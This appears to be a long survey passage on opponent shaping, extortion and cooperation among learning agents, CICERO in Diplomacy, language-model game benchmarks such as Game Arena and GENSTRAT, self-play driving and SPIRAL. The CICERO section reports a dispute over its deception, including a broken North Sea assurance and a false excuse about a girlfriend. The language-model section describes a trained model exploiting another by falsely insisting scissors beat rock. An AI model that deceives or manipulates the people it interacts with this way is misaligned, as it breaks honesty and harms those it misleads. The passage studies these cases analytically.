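In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that the pressure to extort can itself lead to cooperation. They trained agents that base each move on all the previous rounds of a 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to learn to identify it and respond to it during the game.

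This ability made them vulnerable to extortion. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to the fixed strategies, and a new agent trained against it learned to extort it. But when two such extorters trained against each other, both moved towards cooperation. Agents trained on the mixture of opponents from the start also came to cooperate. Agents defected if the researchers told them whom they were facing, or if they trained only against another learner.

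### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much simpler way to shape an opponent. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the player's average action in that situation. Standard reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage A¹ is positive. Advantage alignment replaces A¹ at time t with

A¹ₜ + βγ(Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ)A²ₜ

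The sum covers the agent's own past advantages, A²ₜ is the other player's current advantage, γ discounts over time, and β sets the strength of the shaping. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive and the agent learns actions that help the other player, but if it has gone badly, the agent learns ones that hurt them.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the other player. If the agent's only earlier advantage, one round ago, was +2, the adjusted value is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 2.24, so cooperation becomes more likely. If it was −2, the adjusted value is −4.24 and cooperation becomes less likely. Agents trained this way learned a strategy resembling tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's extra term also multiplies the two players' advantages.

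The method avoids second derivatives, so it works with larger networks. Duque and colleagues tested it on Commons Harvest, a game in which seven players pick apples and can strip a patch bare, after which it stops growing back. Five copies of their best agent played alongside two greedy agents and scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.94 for the best other method. During training, though, the method needs the other players' advantages, and therefore their rewards.

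*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DUOS, a method that does not need such information once training is over. It trains a network to act as the agent's learning rule. After each 20-round match, the network adjusts the agent's strategy using only the agent's payoffs and the moves it has seen. Over 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma against a DUOS agent, an ordinary learner's cooperation rose from about half of rounds to 92.9%, while the DUOS agent's fell to 16.4%. When two copies of DUOS played each other, they were cooperating in 99.8% of rounds by the end.

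To check that DUOS was shaping the learner, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the start. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation had depended on how DUOS changed its strategy over time.

DUOS had the best average result across five games, but it did not shape opponents in all of them. In the Coin Game, its rule was ordinary reinforcement learning. In Chicken, using the rule it learned in the prisoner's dilemma, it mostly crashed against M-FOS and another shaping method because neither side yielded. Lee and colleagues left advantage alignment out of the comparison because their version did not reproduce the published results, so the ranking does not show whether DUOS or advantage alignment is better.

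### Shaping between language models

Language models learn some tendency to cooperate from human text, but reinforcement learning can remove it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models to maximise their own rewards in three games, and all the models became greedy.

In one of the games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. The players earn the most together when they reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to the one who values them more. The table shows average rewards for models trained to be greedy, to maximise the players' joint reward, or with advantage alignment.

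| Players | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint reward and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment and joint reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost little to greedy players. It took somewhat more than its share from the model trained on joint reward. A new model trained to earn as much as possible against a frozen advantage-alignment model learned to cooperate with it. Another new model, trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock.

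Training was unreliable, however. Two of the eight advantage-alignment runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different base model, Olmo 3, broke down.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS's approach to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The shaper receives a running count of past results in its prompt and updates only after its opponent has updated several times. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player 1 point, the shaper scored 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10.

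The same method helped both players in Stag Hunt, where players score more by hunting a stag together than by hunting hares alone, but a player who hunts the stag alone fails. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each because they usually hunted hares. With a shaper, both players scored 3.96. Whether shaping hurts the other player therefore depends partly on the game. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test persuasion, because their agents could only choose moves.

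### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

The board game Diplomacy relies heavily on persuasion. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for territory. They negotiate in private before each turn, but no rule makes them keep their promises. They then all reveal their written orders at the same time. Every unit has the same strength, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, often an ally's.

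In seven-player Diplomacy, an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a fair share, and a program's results depend on whether other players cooperate with it. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues used self-play to train an agent for the version without messages. The agent was superhuman in a two-player version, but its strategy in the seven-player game was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games.

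Agents trained through self-play can also fail to learn what people consider fair. Suppose one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. A purely self-interested responder accepts a single point, so a proposer trained against such responders learns to offer almost nothing. People often refuse such offers. In Diplomacy, a player who offers allies so little may soon lose them.

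Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues addressed this in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022) with a method called piKL. It starts from a strategy τ that imitates human players and looks for a strategy π that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(π, τ)

Q(a) is the estimated value of action a. The penalty resembles the one in Ataraxos, but it keeps the strategy close to human play instead of random play. For fixed values, the solution is

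π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, piKL plays B 23% of the time. With λ = 0.02, it plays B 94% of the time. A move that people almost never make needs a much larger advantage before piKL will choose it.

In Diplomacy, piKL repeats this calculation for every player, since the value of each player's orders depends on everyone else's. In games without messages, it predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better.

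### How CICERO connects plans and messages

Meta's research team added negotiation in a program called CICERO, which they described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). CICERO repeats four steps during each turn:

1. **Predict.** A model trained on human games predicts every player's orders from the board and CICERO's conversations.
2. **Plan.** A version of piKL revises these predictions to account for each player's interests, and CICERO chooses its own orders in response.
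3. **Write.** A language model receives CICERO's planned orders, together with orders it would like the recipient to give and that the recipient might plausibly accept. It writes a message consistent with both.
4. **Filter.** Other models reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would damage CICERO's position.

A reply can change the predictions and therefore the plan. To train the language model, the team needed to know what human players were planning when they wrote each message. The game records did not contain these plans, so another model inferred likely orders from the messages and the state of the game.

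CICERO played 40 games anonymously in an online league, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. No player's in-game messages suggested that they thought it was a program. The games were fast and the opponents were of mixed ability. Like DeepNash's opponents on Gravon, they had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses.

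### Did CICERO deceive its opponents?

Meta's researchers described CICERO as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. They based its messages on the orders it intended to give that turn. This made it easier to coordinate with allies, even though it could reveal a planned attack to its target. On this view, when CICERO broke a promise, it had usually changed its plan after sending the message.

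Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024). In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England it would defend them if anyone invaded there, and let Germany know once England believed it. In another game, a technical failure kept CICERO offline for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by writing that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

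The two sides partly use different standards. Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth, whatever happens inside the program. Meta's researchers emphasised how CICERO generated its messages. But basing a message on this turn's orders does not make a promise about later turns reliable, and CICERO's planning did not reward keeping its word for its own sake. The North Sea episode is hard to explain as a simple change of plan, because CICERO made its agreement with Germany before it gave England its assurance. The girlfriend message was plainly false, though it looks more like imitation of human chat than a strategic lie.

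Later research suggests that CICERO won mainly through good tactics. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between people and CICERO and compared what players said with what they did. CICERO consistently outplayed the people but was poor at persuading or deceiving them. A related Meta agent, Diplodocus, had already played well using tactics alone. In a 200-game tournament without messages, two versions of it had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games.

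## Language models as players

In CICERO, a language model wrote the messages and a separate planner chose the moves. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 can also choose the moves itself. A program called a harness describes the situation in words, the model writes out its reasoning and a move, and the harness enters the move into the game. The model's weights don't change during the game, so it can learn about an opponent only from the record of play in its prompt.

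A language model can also write an illegal move, which a chess engine never does. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess test that gives the model the position and all the previous moves, but no list of legal ones. After an illegal move, the test harness returns only a message that the move is invalid. A model that fails to give a legal move four times in a row loses the game.

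A model may win because it understands its opponent, because it plays well in general, or because the opponent makes illegal moves. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) therefore measures payoff, prediction and belief separately. Suppose an opponent will choose left with probability 0.55, and the model earns a point for matching it. A model that forecasts 0.95 will make the better choice, left, while one that forecasts 0.45 will choose right, even though its forecast is closer to the true probability. "Belief" here means what the opponent expects the model to do. A model can forecast the opponent's move by counting past moves, without working out this expectation.

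### Game Arena

Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle launched Game Arena in 2025. It began with chess, and OpenAI's o3 won the first exhibition tournament, according to Chessdom. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, arguing that real decisions, unlike chess, rarely involve perfect information.

The table shows results for some of the models available in February 2026. The weakest model's chess rating is set to 0. The poker results are big blinds won per 100 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em.

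| Model | Chess rating | Poker result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost at poker, where it was very cautious. It folded its big blind to 44% of raises, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5 mini lost more than it would have by folding every hand, which loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

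Ranking poker players takes a very large number of hands because luck strongly affects the results. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 20,000 hands, using every deal twice with the seats swapped. Each model played about 180,000 hands, compared with about 3,800 in an earlier contest called PokerBattle. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so 47 times as many hands reduce it about sevenfold, even before accounting for the repeated deals. The results put GPT-5.2 clearly first and GPT-5 mini clearly last, but did not fully separate close neighbours such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were about 5 big blinds apart.

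The poker test also lets models study their opponents. Each episode lasts 100 hands, and the prompt includes every earlier hand in the episode. The harness reveals both players' cards after each hand, even if someone folded, which removes the main difficulty that Southey and colleagues faced. Models are instructed to play close to equilibrium and deviate only to exploit an opponent. But the win rates do not separate what a model gained by adapting from what it gained by playing well in general.

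In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. Because teams and roles differ, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 31,472 games to estimate how much each model contributed in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest and did well on both teams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its team less likely to win when it played the Seer, a villager with private information about who the werewolves are. It may have had trouble sharing what it knew without attracting suspicion.

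The latest standings are from November 2026. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines results from ten games into one rating for each of 39 models. The games include chess, checkers, poker and bargaining, but not Werewolf.

| Model | Combined rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 |

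Gemini 4 Carbon leads the second-ranked model by 63 points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of their games. Models with similar overall ratings can still perform very differently on individual games. In an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating, but Opus did better at most of the board games, while Sol won their poker episodes 118–82.

The new system also reduces the cost of ranking models. Once its confidence that one model is stronger than another exceeds 95%, it schedules fewer matches between them. Pairs of models played an average of about 7,900 hands of poker, out of a maximum of 20,000. Poker still accounted for 72.5% of the spending on model use, at roughly $35 for each 100-hand episode. The system's results cover only 28 models and stop in early October.

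### When opponents break the rules

Illegal moves can distort a ranking because they give the other side wins. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. The next table shows how many final-stage games included at least one invalid action.

| Game | What players do | Games with an invalid action |
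|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, three players | Exchange messages, then cooperate or defect | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | Divide troops among battlefields | 8.5% |
| Codenames | Give a teammate one-word clues to secret words | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Find or protect hidden traitors, as in Werewolf | 50.3% |

In Codenames, an illegal clue ended the game, so a team could win without finding its words. In Secret Mafia, a few agents made so many errors that the ranking partly measured who survived other players' mistakes. The organisers consider the results from Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma easier to interpret.

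Training mattered more than model size in at least one track of the competition. The team In2AI used reinforcement learning to train an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model came first in the track that combined Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma, ahead of an agent that used GPT-5 without further training.

Adding a memory of other players did not always help. In Secret Mafia, one agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7% when its developers added a module for remembering events and deducing roles. After they trained the model on examples from a stronger one, the same design had a win rate of 45%. Another team's 8-billion-parameter model also played worse with a memory module. Models without this extra training may write unreliable summaries and then base later decisions on them.

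Deduction was harder than deception for some agents. One team raised its villagers' win rate from 16% to 60%, while its mafia players won between 88% and 96%. The mafia know who is on their side, but the villagers have to infer this from what others say and do.

### New games and perfect opponents

Well-known games raise another problem, because a model's training data may describe good strategies for them. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a program that generates new two-player betting games. In one game, players hold three cards each from an eight-card deck and may risk a chip to look at one of the opponent's cards. Each king lowers a hand's score at the showdown.

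In one study, researchers selected 50 varied games and had 12 language models play 40,412 matches. Each model received the rulebook, all the game information it was allowed to see and a list of legal actions. The researchers then estimated each model's strength in chips per game. The difference between two models' strengths predicts how many more chips per game one will gain than the other.

GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72, followed by GPT-5.4 with +0.64 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with +0.63 each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored +0.45, while Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56. The order at the top is uncertain, especially for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, which joined later and played only three to five opponents each.

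Shadarevian and colleagues could compute an equilibrium for 27 of the games. Five frontier models broke even against equilibrium play, averaging −0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. In 99.1% of its decisions, GPT-6 Astra chose an action that earned at least as much as any other would have against the equilibrium strategy.

A model that breaks even against an equilibrium player can still be easy to exploit, as with the Leduc agents trained on weak players. The strongest models were predictable, because they almost always chose the same action where an equilibrium player would randomise. The researchers estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal from the top models this way. That estimate assumes the model plays the equilibrium strategy everywhere else, so it does not measure full exploitability. The hardest games were also too large to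 solve.

Another experiment tested whether models can find a best response to a strategy they know. Three models wrote complete playing programs for 20 games. Other models then played against these programs, with or without a description of the program's strategy in the rulebook. Including the description added an average of 0.72 chips a game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30).

For five of the solved games, Shadarevian and colleagues could also compute the best and worst possible responses to each program. The table puts the models' results on a scale where the worst response scores 0 and the best scores 1. (Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error.)

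| Model | Strategy shown | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two frontier models in the table exploited a known opponent almost perfectly, while Llama gained nothing from the information in these games.

Models did not benefit similarly from reasoning about an opponent whose strategy they had not been shown. The researchers used another language model to score 9,778 written explanations of moves. Models that reasoned more about private information tended to win more in games where it mattered most, as did models that planned ahead more in games where later play mattered most. Models that reasoned more about the opponent did not win more, even in games where the best action depended strongly on who the opponent was.

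Opponent modelling may still be useful to a language model. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know whom they were facing, so they had only a few actions from which to learn about the opponent.

### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

Xie and colleagues gave models much more to learn from by having them play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse.

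The main opponents were k-ToM agents, which learn from the other player's moves and, at higher levels, reason about how that player learns. The researchers ran the opponents' code, so they knew the exact probability of each opponent's next action and what it expected the model to do. They could therefore run three kinds of test:

- **Live play.** The model plays full matches, and its moves affect what the opponent learns.
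- **Forecasts.** The model sees a recorded history and estimates the probability of the opponent's next action.
- **Supplied information.** The model also receives facts that it would normally have to infer, such as the opponent's type or current belief.

In live play, larger models did not always do better. Playing as seeker against a level-2 opponent, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost an average of 4.9 points a match, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0.

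Training could improve play without producing good forecasts. After training on examples of good moves, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 went from losing 13.5 points a match as seeker to winning 2.3. A version trained on both good moves and written analysis also improved in live play, but in a small test its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

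Training the same model directly on the opponents' action probabilities worked better, as long as the prompt identified the opponent's type and settings. The error was 0.012 with this information and 0.052 without it. Leaving the information out of half the training examples reduced the error when the model had only the game history, from 0.049 to 0.034, but made forecasts for the simplest k-ToM opponent worse.

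Xie and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4, which is not the newest model and has a combined Game Arena rating about 105 points below GPT-6 Astra's. When GPT-5.4 had to estimate the opponent's belief from the history, it chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers replaced its estimate with the correct belief, this rose to 96.3%, and its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

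GPT-5.4 was much less reliable at inferring the belief. In a separate test on 24 matches, its belief reports had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50%. Asking it to report the belief before forecasting the action did not reliably improve the forecast.

The jump to 96.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because a correct belief about the opponent almost determines the best choice in this game. A hider that expects the seeker to look on the left will probably hide on the right. The 54 decisions also came from only six recorded matches. Still, the result fits the GENSTRAT experiment with programs, where frontier models also did much better when they were given information about the opponent than when they had to infer it.

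### Building a model of the opponent in steps

One way to help with this inference is to give the language model a fixed procedure for studying its opponent. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, use a structural causal model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. At first, arrows run directly from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's action. The agent then repeats four steps:

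1. **Explain.** After the opponent acts, the language model writes down how the opponent might have reached its decision.
2. **Extract.** It turns the explanation into intermediate variables, such as what the opponent expected others to do, and adds them to the diagram.
3. **Prune.** It merges variables that mean the same thing and keeps only those that come up most often.
4. **Predict.** It works through the diagram from the observations to the next action. At each point, it consults examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent.

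One test was a game in which each player chooses a number from 1 to 100, and the number closest to 80% of the average wins. If the others average 50, the best choice is about 40. If the others all expect this and choose 40, the best choice is about 32. The game therefore rewards reasoning one step further than the other players, as in level-k reasoning.

The full method won an average of 53% of its games across seven kinds of opponent, compared with 45% for a method based on level-k reasoning and 8% for the plain language model. Cao and colleagues also tested the full method by adding its parts one at a time against an opponent that reasons step by step.

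| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With a fixed diagram | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate variables | 27.1% | 51% |
| With pruning | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of correct reasoning | 25.3% | 61% |

The win rate did not rise in proportion to the drop in prediction error. The fixed diagram reduced the error by 12.6 percentage points and raised the win rate by 15. The intermediate variables reduced the error by only another 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 32. Because the closest guess wins, a slightly better guess can change the outcome.

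The method used GPT-4o, a much older model than those at the top of Game Arena, so the gain might be smaller with a newer one. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the arrows are guesses based on observed play. The arrows do not establish what caused the opponent's decisions.

### Training a model to reason about reasoning

Another approach changes the model's weights so that it reasons about its opponent without an added procedure. He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer four questions before each move:

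- What was the opponent trying to do on its last turn?
- What does the opponent expect me to do now?
- What am I trying to do?
- What will the opponent do next?

During training, the opponent answers the same questions as the model, so the training program can check three of the model's answers. The program compares the aim the model attributes to the opponent with the aim the opponent wrote down, the expectation the model attributes to the opponent with the opponent's prediction, and the model's own prediction with the opponent's next action. A copy of the original language model rates the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, and the average is the reasoning score.

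The program generates several answers for each turn and calculates how far each reasoning score is above or below the group's average. It adds this, with a weight ω, to the usual measure of how well the game went:

A = A_game + ω · A_reasoning

The model therefore gets feedback on its reasoning at every turn. If it loses after reading the opponent correctly, training can still reward that reasoning. The opponent's private answers are needed only during training.

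The next table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Where two numbers appear, they are the scores for playing first and second, in that order. The last three games did not appear in training.

| Game | Opponent | Qwen3-4B | After training | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Tree search, 1,000 simulations | 67 / 69 | 78 / 73 | 82 / 87 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | Equilibrium strategy | 71 / 70 | 94 / 90 | 78 / 87 |
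| Mini-Hanabi | None (cooperative) | 58 | 80 | 86 |
| Connect Four | Tree search, 100 simulations | 63 / 58 | 76 / 69 | 97 / 72 |
| Leduc poker | Equilibrium strategy | 61 / 56 | 70 / 67 | 81 / 95 |
| Simple Hanabi | None (cooperative) | 56 | 69 | 73 |

He and colleagues report an average improvement of 22.1%. The reasoning score seems to have mattered, since training in Mini-Hanabi without it did not raise the model above the baseline. Some of the improvement carried over to related games, although GPT-5 mini remained ahead in all three.

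The trained model scored higher because it made fewer costly mistakes. These scores do not show that it learned to exploit opponents, since its poker opponent played an equilibrium strategy, which has no weakness to exploit. Training the model to predict its opponent may have helped it play better in general. Testing it against weak players with different habits would show whether it can also adapt to a particular opponent.

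Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind in *SAGE*, using a method that needs no training. They gave a language model the equilibrium strategy as a starting point and probabilities for several common playing styles, which the model updated during play. It also received suggestions about what it might have overlooked in similar past situations. Its average winnings against six types of opponent in Leduc poker rose from 0.78 to 1.14 a game. A model given only the equilibrium strategy won 0.95, so that strategy accounted for about half of the gain.

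## What game results show about strategy outside games

A program's win over a champion can support several different claims, and each needs its own evidence. The win alone does not show that the program is good at strategy in general.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The program is stronger than the players it met | Enough games to outweigh luck, under conditions that favour neither side |
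| It is hard to exploit | An exact calculation in a small game, or determined attacks that fail in a large one |
| It has a useful model of this opponent | Play that changes with the opponent, and winnings that fall when the program loses its record of that opponent |
| It can handle new situations | Tests with rules, players or conditions that did not occur in training |

Most match results show only how well a program plays against the opponents it faced. For example, Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Those games involved a wider range of opponents than its three-week series against Pim Niemeijer, but they hardly tested exploitability because each opponent had little time to look for a weakness. The Niemeijer series was a better test of that.

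A game-playing program can have one strategic ability and lack another. KataGo is superhuman at Go but loses to adversaries trained against it. A poker program that plays an equilibrium strategy is hard to exploit but has no model of its opponent. Agents trained by self-play in Overcooked worked well with copies of themselves but badly with people.

Ability in new situations is also a matter of degree. A new opponent in a familiar game is a small change, and GENSTRAT's newly generated games are a larger one, but even those games come with a complete rulebook and a list of legal actions.

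### What a game supplies

Suppose two people are negotiating over a used car. No rulebook lists their options, so the seller can mention another buyer, offer to include winter tyres or walk away. Each has only a rough idea of what the car is worth to them and knows even less about what it is worth to the other. The buyer's partner may have to approve the price, so the number of players is unclear. The two will probably never negotiate again.

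The methods in the earlier sections rely on conditions that are missing outside games. Counterfactual regret minimization needs a payoff for every possible ending. Opponent models need repeated interaction, because detecting a habit takes many observations. Exploitability has no definite value until someone specifies the rules and payoffs.

Self-play also needs a simulator. Sokota and colleagues' Stratego simulator runs millions of updates a second and reproduces the rules exactly. They conclude that practical AI is within reach for many strategic problems, but only those "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". A simulator of the car negotiation would need an accurate model of how people bargain, which is much of what the program is meant to learn.

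### Self-play on the road

Driving lies between these cases, because a simulator can reproduce roads and cars fairly well but other drivers less well. In 2022 Sony presented Gran Turismo Sophy, an AI that had beaten some of the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Racing combines fine control of a car with overtaking and blocking. But Sophy raced in the same simulator it had trained in, so its wins do not show that it could drive a real car.

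Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues applied self-play to ordinary traffic in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their system, Gigaflow, trained a single policy to control vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians without any recordings of human driving. According to *SHRED* (2026), the variety among these road users came mainly from settings given to the shared network. Some settings change how much weight an agent gives to collisions or comfort, so self-play includes both careful and reckless drivers. This gives a single network some of the variety of population training.

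Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, report that Gigaflow's drivers covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The other road users in that test had also been trained through self-play. A harder test used CARLA, a separate simulator with its own traffic and more complex vehicle physics. Gigaflow scored above 90 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, but it had already trained on CARLA's maps.

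Sisask and colleagues trained smaller networks in a similar way on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. They then tested the networks in CARLA. The driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for breaking rules.

| CARLA routes | Gigaflow's score | Tartu transformer's score | Route completed by the Tartu transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 93 | 29 | 84% |
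| LAV | 99 | 17 | 80% |
| Longest6 | 92 | 23 | 67% |

The two systems differ in size, training and maps, so the table does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar roads. The individual failures are more informative. The Tartu transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow, but it often broke traffic rules.

Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of the system's red-light violations in CARLA. They estimate that about 84% came from a difference between CARLA's rules and those of the training simulator. The training simulator penalised a car only if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully in the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which the training simulator did not penalise.

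Other failures occurred when traffic behaved differently from copies of the policy. Sometimes the car tried to overtake while another was approaching. Both braked in time, but then neither moved again. The policy may have learned to wait during self-play, where the approaching car would be a copy that also had an incentive to clear the road.

During training, Sisask and colleagues randomly made each car's steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than the policy's commands, without including the change in the policy's input. Models trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA.

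Self-play may not always be the important factor. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that trained as one car among recorded and scripted traffic with one that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding cars. Self-play had no consistent advantage across six tests.

Success in simulated traffic also does not show that a program can share a road with people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play drivers can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), more self-play on a new city's map helps a policy adapt to the roads. Because this is further training, it does not show that the original policy could already drive there.

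### From simple games to mathematics

Training on games might also improve reasoning unrelated to games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game. The same model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The only reward was for the result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

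Going first is an advantage in some games, so the training program subtracts b, a running average of past results for that game and seat:

A = R − b

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a reward of 0.4, subtracting that average changes the player's reward for a win from 1 to 0.6 and for a loss from −1 to −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

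Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7. Training against a fixed opponent helped less, because the model stopped improving once it found strategies that beat that opponent. Gains varied between models, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by only 2.0 points.

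Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned general habits of reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the game records they examined and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. These counts are consistent with that explanation, but they cannot show that the games caused the better solutions.

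The models also improved at games they had not trained on. The table gives win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before game training | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| After self-play on the three training games | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Instruction-tuned model without this training | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |

The last row suggests that much of the improvement may have come from game training teaching the model to read the task and give a usable answer, which ordinary instruction training also does. A base model has had little training in following instructions, and this one won fewer games of tic-tac-toe than a player choosing random moves.

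Later work found smaller gains or other ways to produce them. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran SPIRAL's official code as a comparison for their own method. The average over the same eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5, less than half the original improvement. About half of that rise came from one mathematics test, and the score on another fell from 50 to 45. Some of these tests are so small that one extra correct answer adds more than three points, so part of the discrepancy could be chance.

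In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the games themselves mattered. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, then averaged its scores on 13 tests.

| What the model imitated | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 45.5 |
| Reasoning and moves in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Reasoning about ordinary problems | 60.8 |
| Reasoning and moves in 29 families of games | 62.5 |
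| Moves in those games, without the reasoning | 28.8 |

Copying a larger, stronger model's reasoning about three games was no better than copying its reasoning about ordinary problems. Self-play on those games then added 0.2 to 1.9 points across four models. These models had already learned a lot from the larger model, which may have left less for them to learn from self-play. The result therefore does not rule out a larger effect in SPIRAL's original setting.

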